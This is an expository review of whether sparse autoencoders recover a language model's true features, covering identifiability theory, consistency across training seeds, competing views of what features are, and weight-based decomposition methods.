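A dictionary is *identifiable* if the data determine it, apart from the order and scale of its columns. Scale is ignored because doubling a decoder direction and halving its latent's activation leaves every reconstruction unchanged. Dictionaries A and B count as the same if A = BPR, where P reorders the columns of B and R multiplies each column by a nonzero number.

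Whether an SAE recovers a network's features depends on whether each activation has only one sparse code in a given dictionary, whether the activations allow only one dictionary, and whether training finds that dictionary.

### Is the code unique?

Suppose three decoder directions lie in a plane at 0, 45 and 90 degrees: (1, 0), (0.71, 0.71) and (0, 1). The second latent alone reproduces the point (1, 1) at strength 1.41, and so do the first and third together, each at strength 1. The code for this point is therefore unique if only one latent may be active, but not if two may be.

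The sparsest code is unique for (1, 1) but not for (2, 1). The point (2, 1) is 2 of the first direction plus 1 of the third, or 1 of the first plus 1.41 of the second, and both codes use two latents. An L1 penalty favours the latter code because its activations sum to 2.41 instead of 3, whichever pair of features produced the point.

The *spark* of a dictionary is the smallest number of its directions that can cancel out, meaning that some weighted sum of them is zero although none of the weights is. It is 3 in this example, because the first direction plus the third minus 1.41 times the second is zero, while no two directions cancel. Song and colleagues trace the idea to Donoho and Elad (2003), in *Optimally sparse representation in general (nonorthogonal) dictionaries via ℓ1 minimization*. Every code with at most *k* active latents is unique if and only if

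spark > 2*k*

If two different codes with at most *k* active latents each gave the same point, subtracting one from the other would leave a combination of at most 2*k* directions that cancels out. A spark of 3 means that no two directions can cancel out but some set of three can, so codes are unique with one active latent but not always with two.

In a space of *n* dimensions, any *n* + 1 directions are linearly dependent, so the spark is at most *n* + 1. Random directions almost always reach this maximum. For the 768 dimensions of GPT-2 Small, that would allow up to 384 active latents, far more than SAEs normally use. For the 512 dimensions of Pythia-70M, the limit is 256, and Lim and colleagues found hardly any stable latents at that setting.

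The features of a language model are not random directions, though, and a small group of them can make the whole dictionary fail the condition. If the seven days of the week lie in a plane and each has its own latent, any three of those latents' directions are linearly dependent, so the spark is at most 3. The spark is also at most 3 for the artificial data with 20 features in a plane, where eight features were active at a time and the condition required a spark of at least 17. Sparsity alone therefore no longer guarantees a unique code. Recovery may still be possible, because the condition covers every combination of latents, including combinations that never occur.

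The condition is also hard to check on a large dictionary, since computing the spark is intractable in general. A common substitute uses the largest absolute cosine similarity between any two directions. Codes are unique if it is below 1/(2*k* − 1), which is about 0.008 for 64 active latents. Random directions in 768 dimensions have an average absolute similarity of about 0.03, so they fail this test even though their codes are almost certainly unique.

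### Do the data determine the dictionary?

Even if every activation has a unique code in one dictionary, a different dictionary might fit the same activations. Hillar and Sommer (2011), in *When can dictionary learning uniquely recover sparse data from subsamples?*, worked out when this cannot happen. They assume that *m* directions satisfying the spark condition generated the data, with at most *k* of them active at once. If the data include *k* + 1 examples with random strengths for every possible set of *k* features, then with probability 1, any set of *m* directions that reproduces every data point exactly with at most *k* active is the original dictionary, up to order and scale.

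The case of two active features per data point shows roughly why a dictionary can be unique. Points where features A and B are active lie in one plane, and points where A and C are active lie in another. The two planes meet in a line along the direction of A. Any other dictionary that fits the data must have the same planes, and therefore the same lines. But if A only ever occurs with B, only one plane contains A, so there is no second plane to determine its direction.

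Aharon, Elad and Bruckstein (2006) proved an earlier theorem of this kind in *On the uniqueness of overcomplete dictionaries*. According to Hillar and Sommer, it also required the rival dictionary to satisfy the spark condition and its codes to be as varied as the true ones. Hillar and Sommer's theorem drops those requirements, which makes it more relevant to SAEs, because the trained SAE is the rival dictionary and those properties are hard to verify in it.

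The amount of data is a serious obstacle. With 16 features and three active at a time, there are 560 possible sets, and 2,240 examples are enough. With 16,384 features and 64 active, there are more than 10^180 sets. The theorem gives a sufficient number of examples, not a necessary one, and Hillar and Sommer say that it could probably be reduced. But in this form, the theorem gives no guarantee for any amount of text that anyone could collect.

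Language models may break its other premises too. Every combination of features has to occur, although the features can be statistically dependent. In language models, many combinations never occur. For instance, no activation contains the "lion" feature without the "starts with L" feature, so a dictionary with absorption fits the same data with fewer active latents. The sparsest dictionary is then the wrong one, and even a perfect training algorithm would produce absorption.

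The theorem also needs a known limit on how many features are active at once, and part of a real activation may not be a sparse sum of directions at all. It covers only alternative dictionaries with the same number of directions as the true one. For example, the nine latents for combinations of colour and shape also fit their data exactly, with fewer active at once than in the correct dictionary. Nobody knows the right number of directions for a language model. Finally, the theorem assumes exact reconstruction, which no SAE achieves on real activations.

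### Does training reach it?

Even if only one dictionary fits the data, training may not find it. *On the Identifiability of Overcomplete Dictionaries via the Minimisation Principle Underlying K-SVD* (Schnass) studies when the true dictionary is a local minimum of the objective behind K-SVD, an older dictionary-learning algorithm. The results assume evenly spread directions and feature strengths that are equally likely to be positive or negative, whereas SAE activations are never negative. If the true dictionary is a local minimum, training that starts close enough will stay there, but this tells us little about training from random weights. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso proved that when an SAE's L0 is too low, the correct dictionary is not even a local minimum.

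Chen, Sheen and colleagues (2025) give a stronger result about training in *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs*. Their algorithm keeps adjusting each latent's bias, the constant in its encoder, so that the latent fires rarely but doesn't stop firing altogether. They prove that the algorithm recovers all the true features when the data follow their statistical model and certain conditions hold, and they believe it is the first SAE training method with such a guarantee. An improved version assigns different target firing frequencies to different groups of latents. They report that this version beat the methods they compared it with on reconstruction, sparsity and consistency, on language models with up to 1.5 billion parameters. The proof cannot establish that a language model's activations follow the statistical model, so the evidence that the method works on real networks comes from those comparisons.

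Korznikov and colleagues' experiments on artificial data show how much can go wrong in training alone. Their 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions almost certainly had a spark of 101, so with only about 20 active at once, the codes were unique. When all the features were equally common, the TopK SAE recovered them almost perfectly, so the data contained enough information to find them, but the other SAEs failed. Korznikov and colleagues think TopK did better because its hard limit on the number of active latents for every input leaves less room for alternative solutions.

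### Consistency as a goal

Song and colleagues accept that SAEs often disagree but think that researchers have given up on consistency too early. Their reasons are largely practical. If latents recur across runs, researchers can reuse descriptions from one SAE in the next and reproduce each other's findings about particular latents. If a company trains an SAE on private data and publishes only the dictionary, outsiders have some reason to trust latents that appeared in several runs. Researchers who use stitching or steering (changing a model's behaviour by adding a latent's direction to its activations) already assume that latents are well defined.

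One proposed score, the pairwise dictionary mean correlation coefficient (PW-MCC), measures how similar two SAEs' dictionaries are. It pairs their latents with the Hungarian algorithm, then averages the absolute cosine similarity between the paired decoder directions. A score of 1 means the dictionaries are the same up to order and scale. The same formula can compare a dictionary with the true features when those are known.

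Song and colleagues also give a theoretical reason to expect consistency from TopK SAEs. If decoding any code with *k* active latents and then encoding the result always returns the original code, two different codes can never produce the same point, so the spark condition holds. They prove that a TopK SAE has this property if it reconstructs its training data perfectly and every code with *k* active latents arises from some training input. No finite training set can meet the second requirement, because activations vary continuously and there are therefore infinitely many such codes. Song and colleagues acknowledge that the requirement cannot be checked in practice and treat varied data as an approximation to it. How close real SAEs come to the ideal SAE in the theorem is an empirical question.

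Their first experiment used 16 artificial features in eight dimensions, with three active at a time, and SAEs with 16 latents. TopK SAEs scored 0.97 against the true features, and SAEs with an L1 penalty scored 0.63. The L1 score is close to chance, since two sets of 16 random directions, paired in the same way, would score roughly 0.6. Random directions score this high because eight dimensions leave little room for directions to be far apart.

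They then gave the SAEs the wrong number of latents. With 160 latents for 80 features, the SAEs matched the true features well (0.95) but matched each other less well (0.77), because several latents matched the same feature well and different runs learned different ones. With 80 latents for 800 features in 20 dimensions, the SAEs scored 0.74 against the true features and 0.62 against each other. Random directions would score about 0.65 and 0.5 in that test, so these scores are weak evidence that the SAEs recovered true features.

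Chance is not a problem for their main result, which comes from a model with 768-dimensional activations. They trained SAEs with 16,384 latents on layer 8 of Pythia-160M, and the TopK SAEs reached a PW-MCC of about 0.80. Common latents were more consistent than rare ones. Latents that fired between 0.1 and 2.4 times per million tokens had an average similarity of 0.51 to their partners, while those that fired more than 26,700 times per million had 0.96. Latents with similar directions also tended to have similar meanings. When a language model rated from 1 to 10 how well the descriptions of two paired latents agreed, the average was 8.3 for pairs with a similarity above 0.58 and 1.7 for the least similar pairs.

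Song and colleagues' average score of 0.80 can be consistent with Paulo and Belrose's shared fractions of 42% and 30%, because those fractions count only pairs above a threshold. If 42% of pairs had a similarity of 0.95 and the rest had 0.69, the average would be 0.80 and only 42% would pass a threshold of 0.7. Song and colleagues' results differ somewhat from this example, since 83% of pairs were above 0.58 and about half of all pairs or more must have been above 0.7 for the average to reach 0.80.

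Most of the remaining gap probably comes from how the studies define a match. Paulo and Belrose's test compares encoder vectors as well as the decoder vectors used in PW-MCC. When Jedryszek and Crook trained SAEs on images of handwritten digits with common default settings, 48% of latents had a decoder match above 0.7 in another run, but fewer than 2% passed the stricter test.

Paulo and Belrose also used larger dictionaries than Song and colleagues, on other parts of the network. Song and colleagues tried a range of settings for each type of SAE and reported the highest PW-MCC, so 0.80 is closer to the best achievable score than to a typical one. TopK was among the most consistent SAE types in their tests, but two other studies, one by Paulo and Belrose and one by Gerasimov and colleagues, found SAEs with an L1 penalty more consistent than TopK. One possible reason is that Song and colleagues'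 L1 SAEs had many rarely active latents, which pulled down the average.

### Four ways to make runs agree

Jedryszek and Crook's penalty on the size of the weights is the simplest method. Besides the gain in strictly shared latents on Pythia-70M, it raised the fraction of surviving latents with a decoder match above 0.7 to about 50%, but only about one in ten latents survived. The surviving latents also seemed better for steering. A language model judged that adding a latent's direction moved the generated text towards the latent's description in 13.0% of trials with the penalty and 6.3% without it. But this comparison excludes 115 of the 300 latents sampled from the penalised SAE, which had no valid description. Counting them as failures would lower the penalised SAE's success rate to 8.0%.

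Wang, Quach and colleagues (2025), in *Enforcing Orderedness in SAEs to Improve Feature Consistency*, extend the idea behind Matryoshka SAEs, where latents in the same group can still swap places. Wang and colleagues make every latent its own group, so the SAE has to reconstruct the activation as well as it can from the first latent, then from the first two, and so on. They tested this on 100 artificial features in 80 dimensions, with five active at a time, and measured the average similarity after one-to-one matching:

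| Type of SAE | Between runs | With the true features |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary TopK | 0.57 | 0.48 |
| Matryoshka, fixed groups | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| Matryoshka, random groups | 0.53 | 0.48 |
| Ordered | 0.66 | 0.81 |

The ordered SAEs also had the lowest reconstruction error, which surprised the researchers. In a second test, with 32 features in 16 dimensions, they were about as consistent as the best alternatives but had higher error.

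The gains on language models are smaller and limited to the first latents in the order. On Gemma 2 2B, with 4,096 latents, ordered SAEs were more consistent than Matryoshka SAEs with random groups over the first 1,024 latents. They lost this advantage somewhere before the 2,048th latent and were less consistent overall. On Pythia-70M the advantage disappeared after about 128 latents, and Matryoshka SAEs with fixed groups were more consistent than ordered ones. Ordered SAEs also take more computation to train, and on Gemma they reconstructed activations slightly less well.

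In *Archetypal SAE*, Fel, Lubana and colleagues (2025) require each decoder direction to be a weighted average of real data points, with nonnegative weights that sum to 1. They developed the method for image models, where they found that small changes to the training data could greatly change an ordinary SAE's dictionary. Older dictionary-learning methods were more stable but reconstructed the data less well, and the archetypal SAE is meant to combine their stability with the ordinary SAE's better reconstruction.

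The restriction can exclude a true feature that never occurs alone. In the example with coloured shapes, every blue object also has a shape. The average of data points closest to pure "blue" is the average of the three blue objects, which also contains a third of each shape and has a similarity of 0.87 to "blue". The decoder's constant vector could correct some of this, but Song and colleagues also worry that the method may gain stability but lose some ability to represent the data.

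Gerasimov and colleagues combine the results of several runs without changing the training objective. They pool the latents from SAEs trained with different seeds, remove near-duplicates, and estimate how often each remaining latent recurs. They use the 16,384 most frequent ones as the starting dictionary of a new SAE, which they train briefly. With a modest number of source SAEs, the new dictionary contained few unstable latents, explained almost as much variance as an ordinary one, and did about as well on standard benchmarks. The main drawback is having to train all the source SAEs, and they point out that the result does not show that a single run could do the same.

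Pooling selects latents because they recur, so their recurrence is expected. It would also discard real features that SAEs don't reliably recover, such as most of the 20 features that lie in a plane in the team's artificial data.

### Agreement on a wrong answer

Song and colleagues treat PW-MCC as a stand-in for agreement with the true features, partly because it was a practical lower bound on that agreement in their artificial tests. This bound does not always hold, since Wang and colleagues' ordinary SAEs had an average similarity of 0.57 to each other but only 0.48 to the true features.

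Two latents that each have a similarity of *g* to a true feature, and whose errors are unrelated, have a similarity of about *g*² to each other. For the ordered SAEs, 0.81² is 0.66, which is just what Wang and colleagues measured. For the ordinary SAEs, 0.48² is only 0.23, far below 0.57. So the ordinary SAEs seem to have made many of the same mistakes in every run. (This is a rough calculation, because it applies the formula to averages.)

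A constraint meant to produce agreement can cause shared mistakes of its own. Wang and colleagues offer a theorem that, under the spark condition, any ordered SAE with the lowest possible loss has exactly the true dictionary, in order of frequency. The earlier example of directions at 0, 45 and 90 degrees suggests that this needs a further condition. Suppose that one feature of strength 1 is active at a time, with frequencies of 40%, 40% and 20%, and that each stage of the reconstruction counts equally. These are the squared errors:

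| | First latent only | First two latents | All three | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True dictionary | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0 | 0.27 |
| First latent at 22.5°, second at 90° | 0.32 | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.18 |

The second dictionary merges the two most common features into a latent that points halfway between them. This dictionary is wrong but has the lowest loss, so every successful training run would converge on it. Giving much more weight to the full reconstruction would restore the true dictionary, but in a language model nobody can check whether the weighting is right.

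Runs can also agree because of how they were initialized, as Paulo and Belrose warned about Gemma Scope. Wang and colleagues trained pairs of SAEs on different datasets but with the same seed. Ordered SAEs then reached an average similarity of 0.8, with their latents in nearly the same order. The researchers suspect this happened because training hardly moves the later latents from their starting weights. If training never changed the decoder directions at all, two SAEs with the same seed would have a PW-MCC of exactly 1, whatever the data contained.

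Korznikov and colleagues built SAEs much like that one to find out what the usual quality tests can detect. They trained the SAEs on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B with 73,728 latents. In one version the decoder directions stayed at their random starting values, and in another the encoder vectors did. In a third, "soft-frozen" version, the decoder directions could move but had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their starting values.

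The soft-frozen SAEs did nearly as well as fully trained ones. A JumpReLU SAE with an L0 of 160 explained 85% of the variance when fully trained and 79% when soft-frozen. For BatchTopK SAEs, a language model using descriptions of the latents predicted whether a text would activate them with an accuracy of 0.90 when the SAEs were fully trained and 0.88 when they were soft-frozen. On a test of editing one fact about a city without changing others, the soft-frozen SAEs matched or exceeded the fully trained ones, scoring up to 0.78.

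The completely random versions did worse on some tests. With a frozen decoder or a frozen encoder, the variance explained fell to about 60%, and the frozen decoder's editing score was 0.57 to 0.62, compared with 0.72 to 0.74 after full training. But the frozen decoder matched the fully trained SAE at an L0 of 225, with an accuracy of 0.70, when a classifier had to recognise a concept from a single latent. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that among tens of thousands of latents, some will match almost any concept by chance. They conclude that the usual tests cannot be used to show that an SAE has found meaningful features, and present this as a criticism of the tests rather than a judgement of SAEs.

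Directions in the soft-frozen version can be partly learned, so "random" is too strong a word for them. A direction with a similarity of 0.8 to its starting value can still have a similarity of 0.6 to something it learned, because 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. That is a lot of learning in a space with 2,304 dimensions, where unrelated directions have a similarity near 0. The near-equal scores may therefore show that partly learned directions are good enough for these tests, rather than that learning makes no difference.

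Retraining with a different seed would probably reveal the problem with these soft-frozen SAEs, which the usual tests miss. If two soft-frozen latents learned the same feature from unrelated starting directions, their similarity would be only about 0.6², or 0.36, well below the usual threshold of 0.7. Latents in fully trained SAEs often match much more closely across seeds, so the directions of these recurring latents cannot come mainly from random initialization. But an error caused by the training objective, such as the latent at 22.5 degrees, would recur under every seed.

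## What a true feature could mean after these results

A latent that recurs under every seed can still be a mistake, and a real feature can fail to recur. Both possibilities matter for a sceptical argument that the results on seeds and dictionary sizes invite:

1. If a network had true units, SAEs that found them would find the same ones whatever the seed or dictionary size.
2. SAE latents often differ between seeds and between sizes.
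3. So SAEs do not list the network's true units.
4. So the network has no true units.

Paulo and Belrose stop at the third step, and Leask and colleagues say they are uncertain whether canonical units exist. The fourth step is a much larger claim, and the first three steps each have a weakness too.

Step 1 holds only for dictionaries large enough to be complete, since smaller ones could each contain a different sample of the true features. Step 2 holds much better for some SAEs than for others. On one layer of GPT-2 Small, the share of latents that almost always recurred ranged from 50% to 81%, depending on the type of SAE and its settings. Step 3 follows for a dictionary as a whole, but some of the latents that recur could still be true units.

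Step 4 also needs the premise that no better method would find a stable list. Without it the inference fails, because SAEs also disagreed about the 20 artificial features that researchers had placed in a plane. Supporting the premise would require showing that several different lists fit the network equally well, including how it uses its activations. This is easy to show for an evenly used circle of hues, where every rotation of the latents works equally well, but nobody has shown it for a language model. Even for the circle, this shows only that no direction within the plane is special, and the plane itself could still be a unit.

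### The strong feature hypothesis

Whether true units exist also depends on what form they are supposed to take. Smith (2024), in *The ‘strong’ feature hypothesis could be wrong*, separates the weak claim that some or many features are directions from the strong claim that all or the vast majority are. (Smith works on interpretability at Google DeepMind but wrote the essay in a personal capacity.)

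*How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) supports the weak claim by citing linear probes that can read properties such as sentiment and the state of a game from a model's activations. But finding many directions tells us little about anything in the model that isn't a direction. People who hope for a canonical list usually also assume monosemanticity, the idea that each direction has a single meaning people can understand in isolation. Together with the strong claim, this implies that a long enough list of features would describe the whole model.

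Smith doubts that the world divides into simple concepts. "Dog" looks like one concept, but it could equally be a compound of breeds. It is hard to say whether a network should have a feature for dogs, for greyhounds or for both, and a longer list of features would not settle the question. The example of coloured shapes comes from Smith's essay, which compares an SAE that memorises all nine combinations to a Borges character who gives every number its own name and cannot see why this is the opposite of a number system.

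A network may also use variables that don't correspond to anything in its input or output. For example, a program that repeats a step ten times keeps a counter, which has an exact role in the computation. If a network had a similar variable, someone who looked only at which texts activate it might find no pattern. A latent's role can also depend on the circuit it is part of. In small Pythia models, Smith found latents that seemed to track whether a noun was singular or plural in one kind of sentence, although the examples that activated them most strongly across all text suggested narrower meanings.

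Smith's most far-reaching argument comes from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who held that a system can know something tacitly, by being disposed to act on it, without representing it anywhere. AlphaZero, a chess program that searches through possible future moves, might choose a move because of a very deep search, and no single internal state would have to contain the reason. Smith would be surprised to find such a search inside a language model and uses the example only as a clear case of tacit knowledge.

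If language models know some things tacitly, a model may be able to state a fact without having a separate feature for it. Unless we assume the strong claim, we can't infer that the London boroughs missing from Claude 3 Sonnet's largest SAE have features that a larger SAE would find.

One reader replied that we cannot tell with existing techniques whether the strong claim is false or is true of features that people cannot interpret. Smith answered that it would count against the claim if a structure had a clear role in the computation but did not break down into single directions. He gave the circles for days of the week as an example. A defender could call the whole circle one feature, but Smith thinks this rescues the hypothesis by making it vaguer.

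Another reader gave a reason to expect features to be directions. If a layer has to combine properties, it helps to keep them in separate subspaces, and if it has to make a yes-or-no decision about one of them, the boundary between yes and no determines a direction perpendicular to that boundary. Smith thought the question was ultimately empirical. He added that the strong claim seems to predict that large or well-tuned SAEs will converge on one set of features, and that he knew of no evidence for this even in toy models. TopK SAEs have since come close to converging on some artificial data, but not on language models.

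In a later retrospective, Smith wrote that he had been too cautious and that the title should have said the hypothesis *is* wrong. He now thinks that versions that include monosemanticity probably never worked, because they lead to an infinite regress. If a model understands a concept by activating a feature for it, something must then explain how the feature understands the concept. He finds it more defensible to say that directions are the network's main internal format, whatever they mean, but he is sceptical of that too. In his view, researchers have largely moved away from the strong hypothesis.

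The regress seems to be a stronger objection to the idea that a canonical list of features would explain the model than to the list itself. To belong on the list, a feature only needs later layers to respond to it, and it doesn't have to understand anything. But the list would explain very little if it left out how the model computes its features and what it does with them.

### Four views of what the network contains

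The experimental results are compatible with at least four views, and each has a reasonable case.

True features may exist and be very specific, as Bricken and colleagues conjectured. Researchers keep finding narrow latents that are interpretable, including an unexpected one for base64-encoded text. Larger dictionaries trained on Claude 3 Sonnet covered rarer concepts, as one would expect if the model had a very large number of features. Dictionaries trained from different seeds could then disagree because each finds a different sample of those features. But training for sparsity can also create narrow latents by combining general ones, and the training objective generally sets no limit on this.

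Till suggests instead that true features are fewer and combine freely. In the earlier example with ten attributes, 30 directions cover all 59,049 combinations, including ones that never occurred in training. This would help a network with limited capacity. Gemma 2 2B also used a general "starts with S" direction where its SAE's general latent did not activate. But the parts that the meta-SAE found left 45% of the variance in the latents' directions unexplained, and a network may well have dedicated features for some important combinations.

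Perhaps the real units are subspaces or curved families (manifolds). The weekday plane in Mistral 7B is the clearest example. Paulo and Belrose suggest that if some features are irreducibly nonlinear, SAEs trained with different seeds may approximate them with different straight directions. This would explain why dictionaries disagree about individual latents yet cover much the same space. The idea fits less well with the half of GPT-2's latents that recur individually, and with the finding that the days of the week in Llama 3.1 8B behave more like seven separate states than a continuous ring.

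Paulo and Belrose hold the remaining view, that a dictionary is a tool for dividing the activation space into categories, which can be divided further. Leask and colleagues advise researchers to try SAEs of several sizes and use whichever best suits the task, such as probing, steering or unlearning (removing knowledge from a model). They acknowledge that their methods do not show which size suits which task.

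This view fits all the results, and it does not make every dictionary equally good, since two dictionaries can both be accurate but suit different purposes. However, it does not explain why sparse autoencoders work. If adding a latent's direction changes a model's behaviour in a predictable way, the network is responding to something, and calling the latent useful does not identify what that is.

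These views can also be true of different parts of one network. The network might store weekdays in a plane, spelling in a few general directions, and some common phrases as features of their own. A researcher can also treat SAEs as tools and still expect a better method to find the network's units. That method would need a criterion other than sparsity.

### Choosing the shortest description

One natural candidate for defining true features is description length, which Ayonrinde and colleagues proposed as a way to limit splitting. For the coloured shapes, it seems to favour the six separate features over the nine combinations. Naming one of nine equally common combinations takes log₂ 9, or 3.17 bits. Naming one of three colours and one of three shapes takes log₂ 3 + log₂ 3, which is the same number. But a dictionary of six directions takes fewer bits to write down than a dictionary of nine,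 so the total description is shorter with six.

But the tie depends on a code that takes for granted that every object has exactly one colour and one shape. With the simpler codes that Ayonrinde and colleagues use for ordinary SAEs, the combinations are cheaper:

| How the code describes an object | Bits with six latents | Bits with nine latents |
|---|---|---|
| Gives the number of each active latent | 5.17 | 3.17 |
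| States separately for every latent whether it is active | 5.51 | 4.53 |
| Relies on there being exactly one colour and one shape | 3.17 | 3.17 |

The size of the dictionary does not change this for long, because the dictionary is encoded only once. If each direction has 768 entries of 8 bits, three extra directions take 18,432 bits. With nine latents, the first code in the table uses 2 fewer bits per object, which makes up for the extra directions after 9,216 objects.

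The separate features therefore give a shorter description only when the code uses the fact that colours exclude one another, and so do shapes. An algorithm could learn these exclusions from the data. Ayonrinde and colleagues consider a similar improvement for hierarchies. Suppose half of all inputs contain an animal, and half of those animals are birds. An ordinary SAE might have one latent for birds and one for all other animals, and stating separately whether each is active takes 1.62 bits per input. Stating whether there is an animal and then, only if there is, whether it is a bird takes 1.5 bits. This code is shorter even though it raises L0 from 0.5 to 0.75, and it avoids absorption because the general "animal" latent stays active on birds.

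Description length can avoid some of the errors that sparsity encourages, but the researcher still has to choose the coding scheme. It also measures how well a dictionary describes the activations, which may contain information the network doesn't use.

### Features of the activations and features of the model

Apollo Research's *Activation space interpretability may be doomed* centers on the distinction between features of the activations, which best describe the statistical patterns in the activations, and features of the model, which the model uses in its computations. The post argues that any method that examines one layer's activations in isolation, including an ordinary SAE, is likely to find features of the activations.

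Suppose a model receives two numbers, *x* and *y*, and every pair (*x*, *y*) in the training data lies on a complicated curve. The model treats the numbers as independent and never uses the curve. Its activations will still contain the curve, and an SAE may use many latents to represent it. Something like this may happen with text, which would fit Heap et al.'s finding that description scores do not distinguish trained networks from random ones.

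The network's calculations can also leave by-products. Suppose ten neurons approximate *x*², and the next layer uses only the one weighted sum that gives the answer. The activations have nine other dimensions, which the next layer does not use. The next layer's weights show which dimension matters, but the activations alone do not.

An SAE that separates colours from shapes does not show that the network separates them too. Suppose an image contains five colours and five shapes at once, in every pairing. Representing it takes ten active latents if each colour and each shape has its own, and 25 if each pair does, so sparsity favours the separate latents here. In the comments, Apollo Research give a general version of this example and point out that the network could still be using the pairs, if those are more convenient for its later computations.

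Several readers objected that researchers can test a latent by changing it and observing the model's behaviour. This gives some evidence, but it may not distinguish the direction the model uses from one that is merely similar. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* also shows that intervening on a subspace can change behaviour as intended, but for a different reason than the researcher supposes.

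Another reader argued that it is valuable to learn that a model represents red things and squares, even if the SAE presents them as "red square". Apollo Research replied that the same defence would apply to individual neurons, which describe the activations without any error. It argued that if researchers have to study the model's later computations to put the features together, the decomposition really comes from that study rather than from the SAE. Apollo Research agrees that its argument is not conclusive.

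### Taking the weights apart

One alternative, called parameter decomposition, is to decompose the network's weights instead of its activations. *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (2025) argues that if training encodes a network's mechanisms in its weights, the weights are the natural place to look for them. The earliest version needed a lot of memory because each component was as large as the whole network. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) introduced a version that needs less memory. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, then applied a further version, VPD, to a complete small language model.

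VPD writes each weight matrix W as a sum of simple pieces and a remainder Δ, which training keeps small:

W = u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + … + Δ

Each piece responds to one direction v in the incoming activation and writes one direction u to the output. If the activation has no component along v, the piece contributes nothing, so deleting it for that input makes no difference. Training optimizes for a set of pieces in which few are necessary on any one input and the others can be weakened or deleted in any combination without changing the model's output much.

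The words "in any combination" matter because the effects of two pieces can cancel out. If the pieces contribute +3 and −3 to the same output, deleting both has no effect, but deleting either one does, so VPD has to count both as necessary. There are far too many combinations to try them all, so training uses random ones and adversarial ones, which an optimiser selects to do the most damage it can.

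This requirement should discourage feature splitting. Suppose VPD replaced a piece that responds to "the" with three pieces, one for each of three subjects, that all still read the same direction. All three would respond to every "the", because a weight matrix has no encoder that can turn two of them off depending on the context, as an SAE does. Deleting any of them would then change the output, so splitting would raise the number of necessary pieces from one to three. Bushnaq and colleagues report less splitting than in transcoders, which resemble SAEs but predict a layer's output from its input.

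The decomposed model has four layers and 67 million parameters. The decomposition allowed 38,912 pieces, of which about 10,000 remained in use, and about 205 were necessary at each position in a text. The unused capacity could mean that the decomposition has a natural size, but units can also go unused because of how training works, as dead latents in SAEs show. The team also tested the pieces by using them to edit by hand how the model predicts emotions.

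The necessary pieces alone reproduce the model only roughly. The original model had a prediction loss of 2.71. The loss was 2.72 with all the pieces but not the remainder, and 2.94 with only the necessary pieces. The original model had reached 2.94 after about 12% of its training. The corresponding figure for the GPT-4 SAE, which replaced just one layer, was 10%, but the models differ so much in size that the comparison means little. When each method was trained in its usual way, VPD damaged predictions less than transcoders did at the same sparsity. This advantage disappeared when the methods had the same training objective, although VPD did better when the test differed from the training.

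The results under adversarial deletion are a more serious problem, because this deletion tests the property that is supposed to make the pieces genuine mechanisms. The team measured how far the model's predictions moved using KL divergence, which is 0 for identical predictions. The divergence was 0.83 after 20 optimiser steps and 25 after 160. Bushnaq and colleagues argue that complete robustness would not be desirable. If so, researchers must decide how much robustness to require.

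Some of VPD's pieces seemed to combine two unrelated computations, so Bushnaq and colleagues added a penalty that favors breaking up pieces that are necessary on many inputs. The training objective now has five terms, and they are not confident that any of them is the best choice. Changing the terms' relative weights could change how finely VPD divides the network, so its pieces would have to recur across such changes, as well as across seeds, before anyone could call them canonical. Bushnaq and colleagues also note that one would first have to accept the philosophical assumption that a real network has "ground truth" mechanisms.

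### Which uses need a canonical list

Much interpretability work can continue without knowing whether a unique, true set of features exists. Smith distinguishes existence proofs from exhaustive guarantees. One latent can be enough to show that a model represents deception, provided that further experiments confirm what the latent does. Guaranteeing that deception plays no part in some behaviour would require a canonical list of features, and even that list would not be enough if models can pursue goals tacitly.

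Comparing models also requires repeatable units. Suppose a researcher trains one SAE on a model before fine-tuning and another afterwards, and 60% of the latents in the second have no counterpart in the first. On Llama 3 8B, changing only the seed left 70% of latents without a counterpart, so the mismatch might have nothing to do with fine-tuning. The researcher could train several SAEs on each model and compare only the latents that recur across that model's SAEs. These latents would not have to be atomic, since a reliable "blue square" latent would be enough to detect a change.

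Finding hypotheses, probing and steering do not need a canonical list of features, because each has its own test. A latent that suggests how a model does something is only a starting point for experiments that could prove the suggestion wrong. A probe that uses latents to recognise a concept can be tested on new examples. Steering succeeds if the model's behaviour changes as intended without too much damage elsewhere. These results stand even if another seed could have produced different latents that worked just as well. Smith reports that people still find SAEs valuable for exploration and debugging, though he leaves open whether they are worth the effort of developing them.

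A failed search is harder to interpret, even in exploratory work. If one SAE has no latent for a concept, an SAE trained with a different random seed may have one, or the network may represent the concept in a form that no single latent captures.
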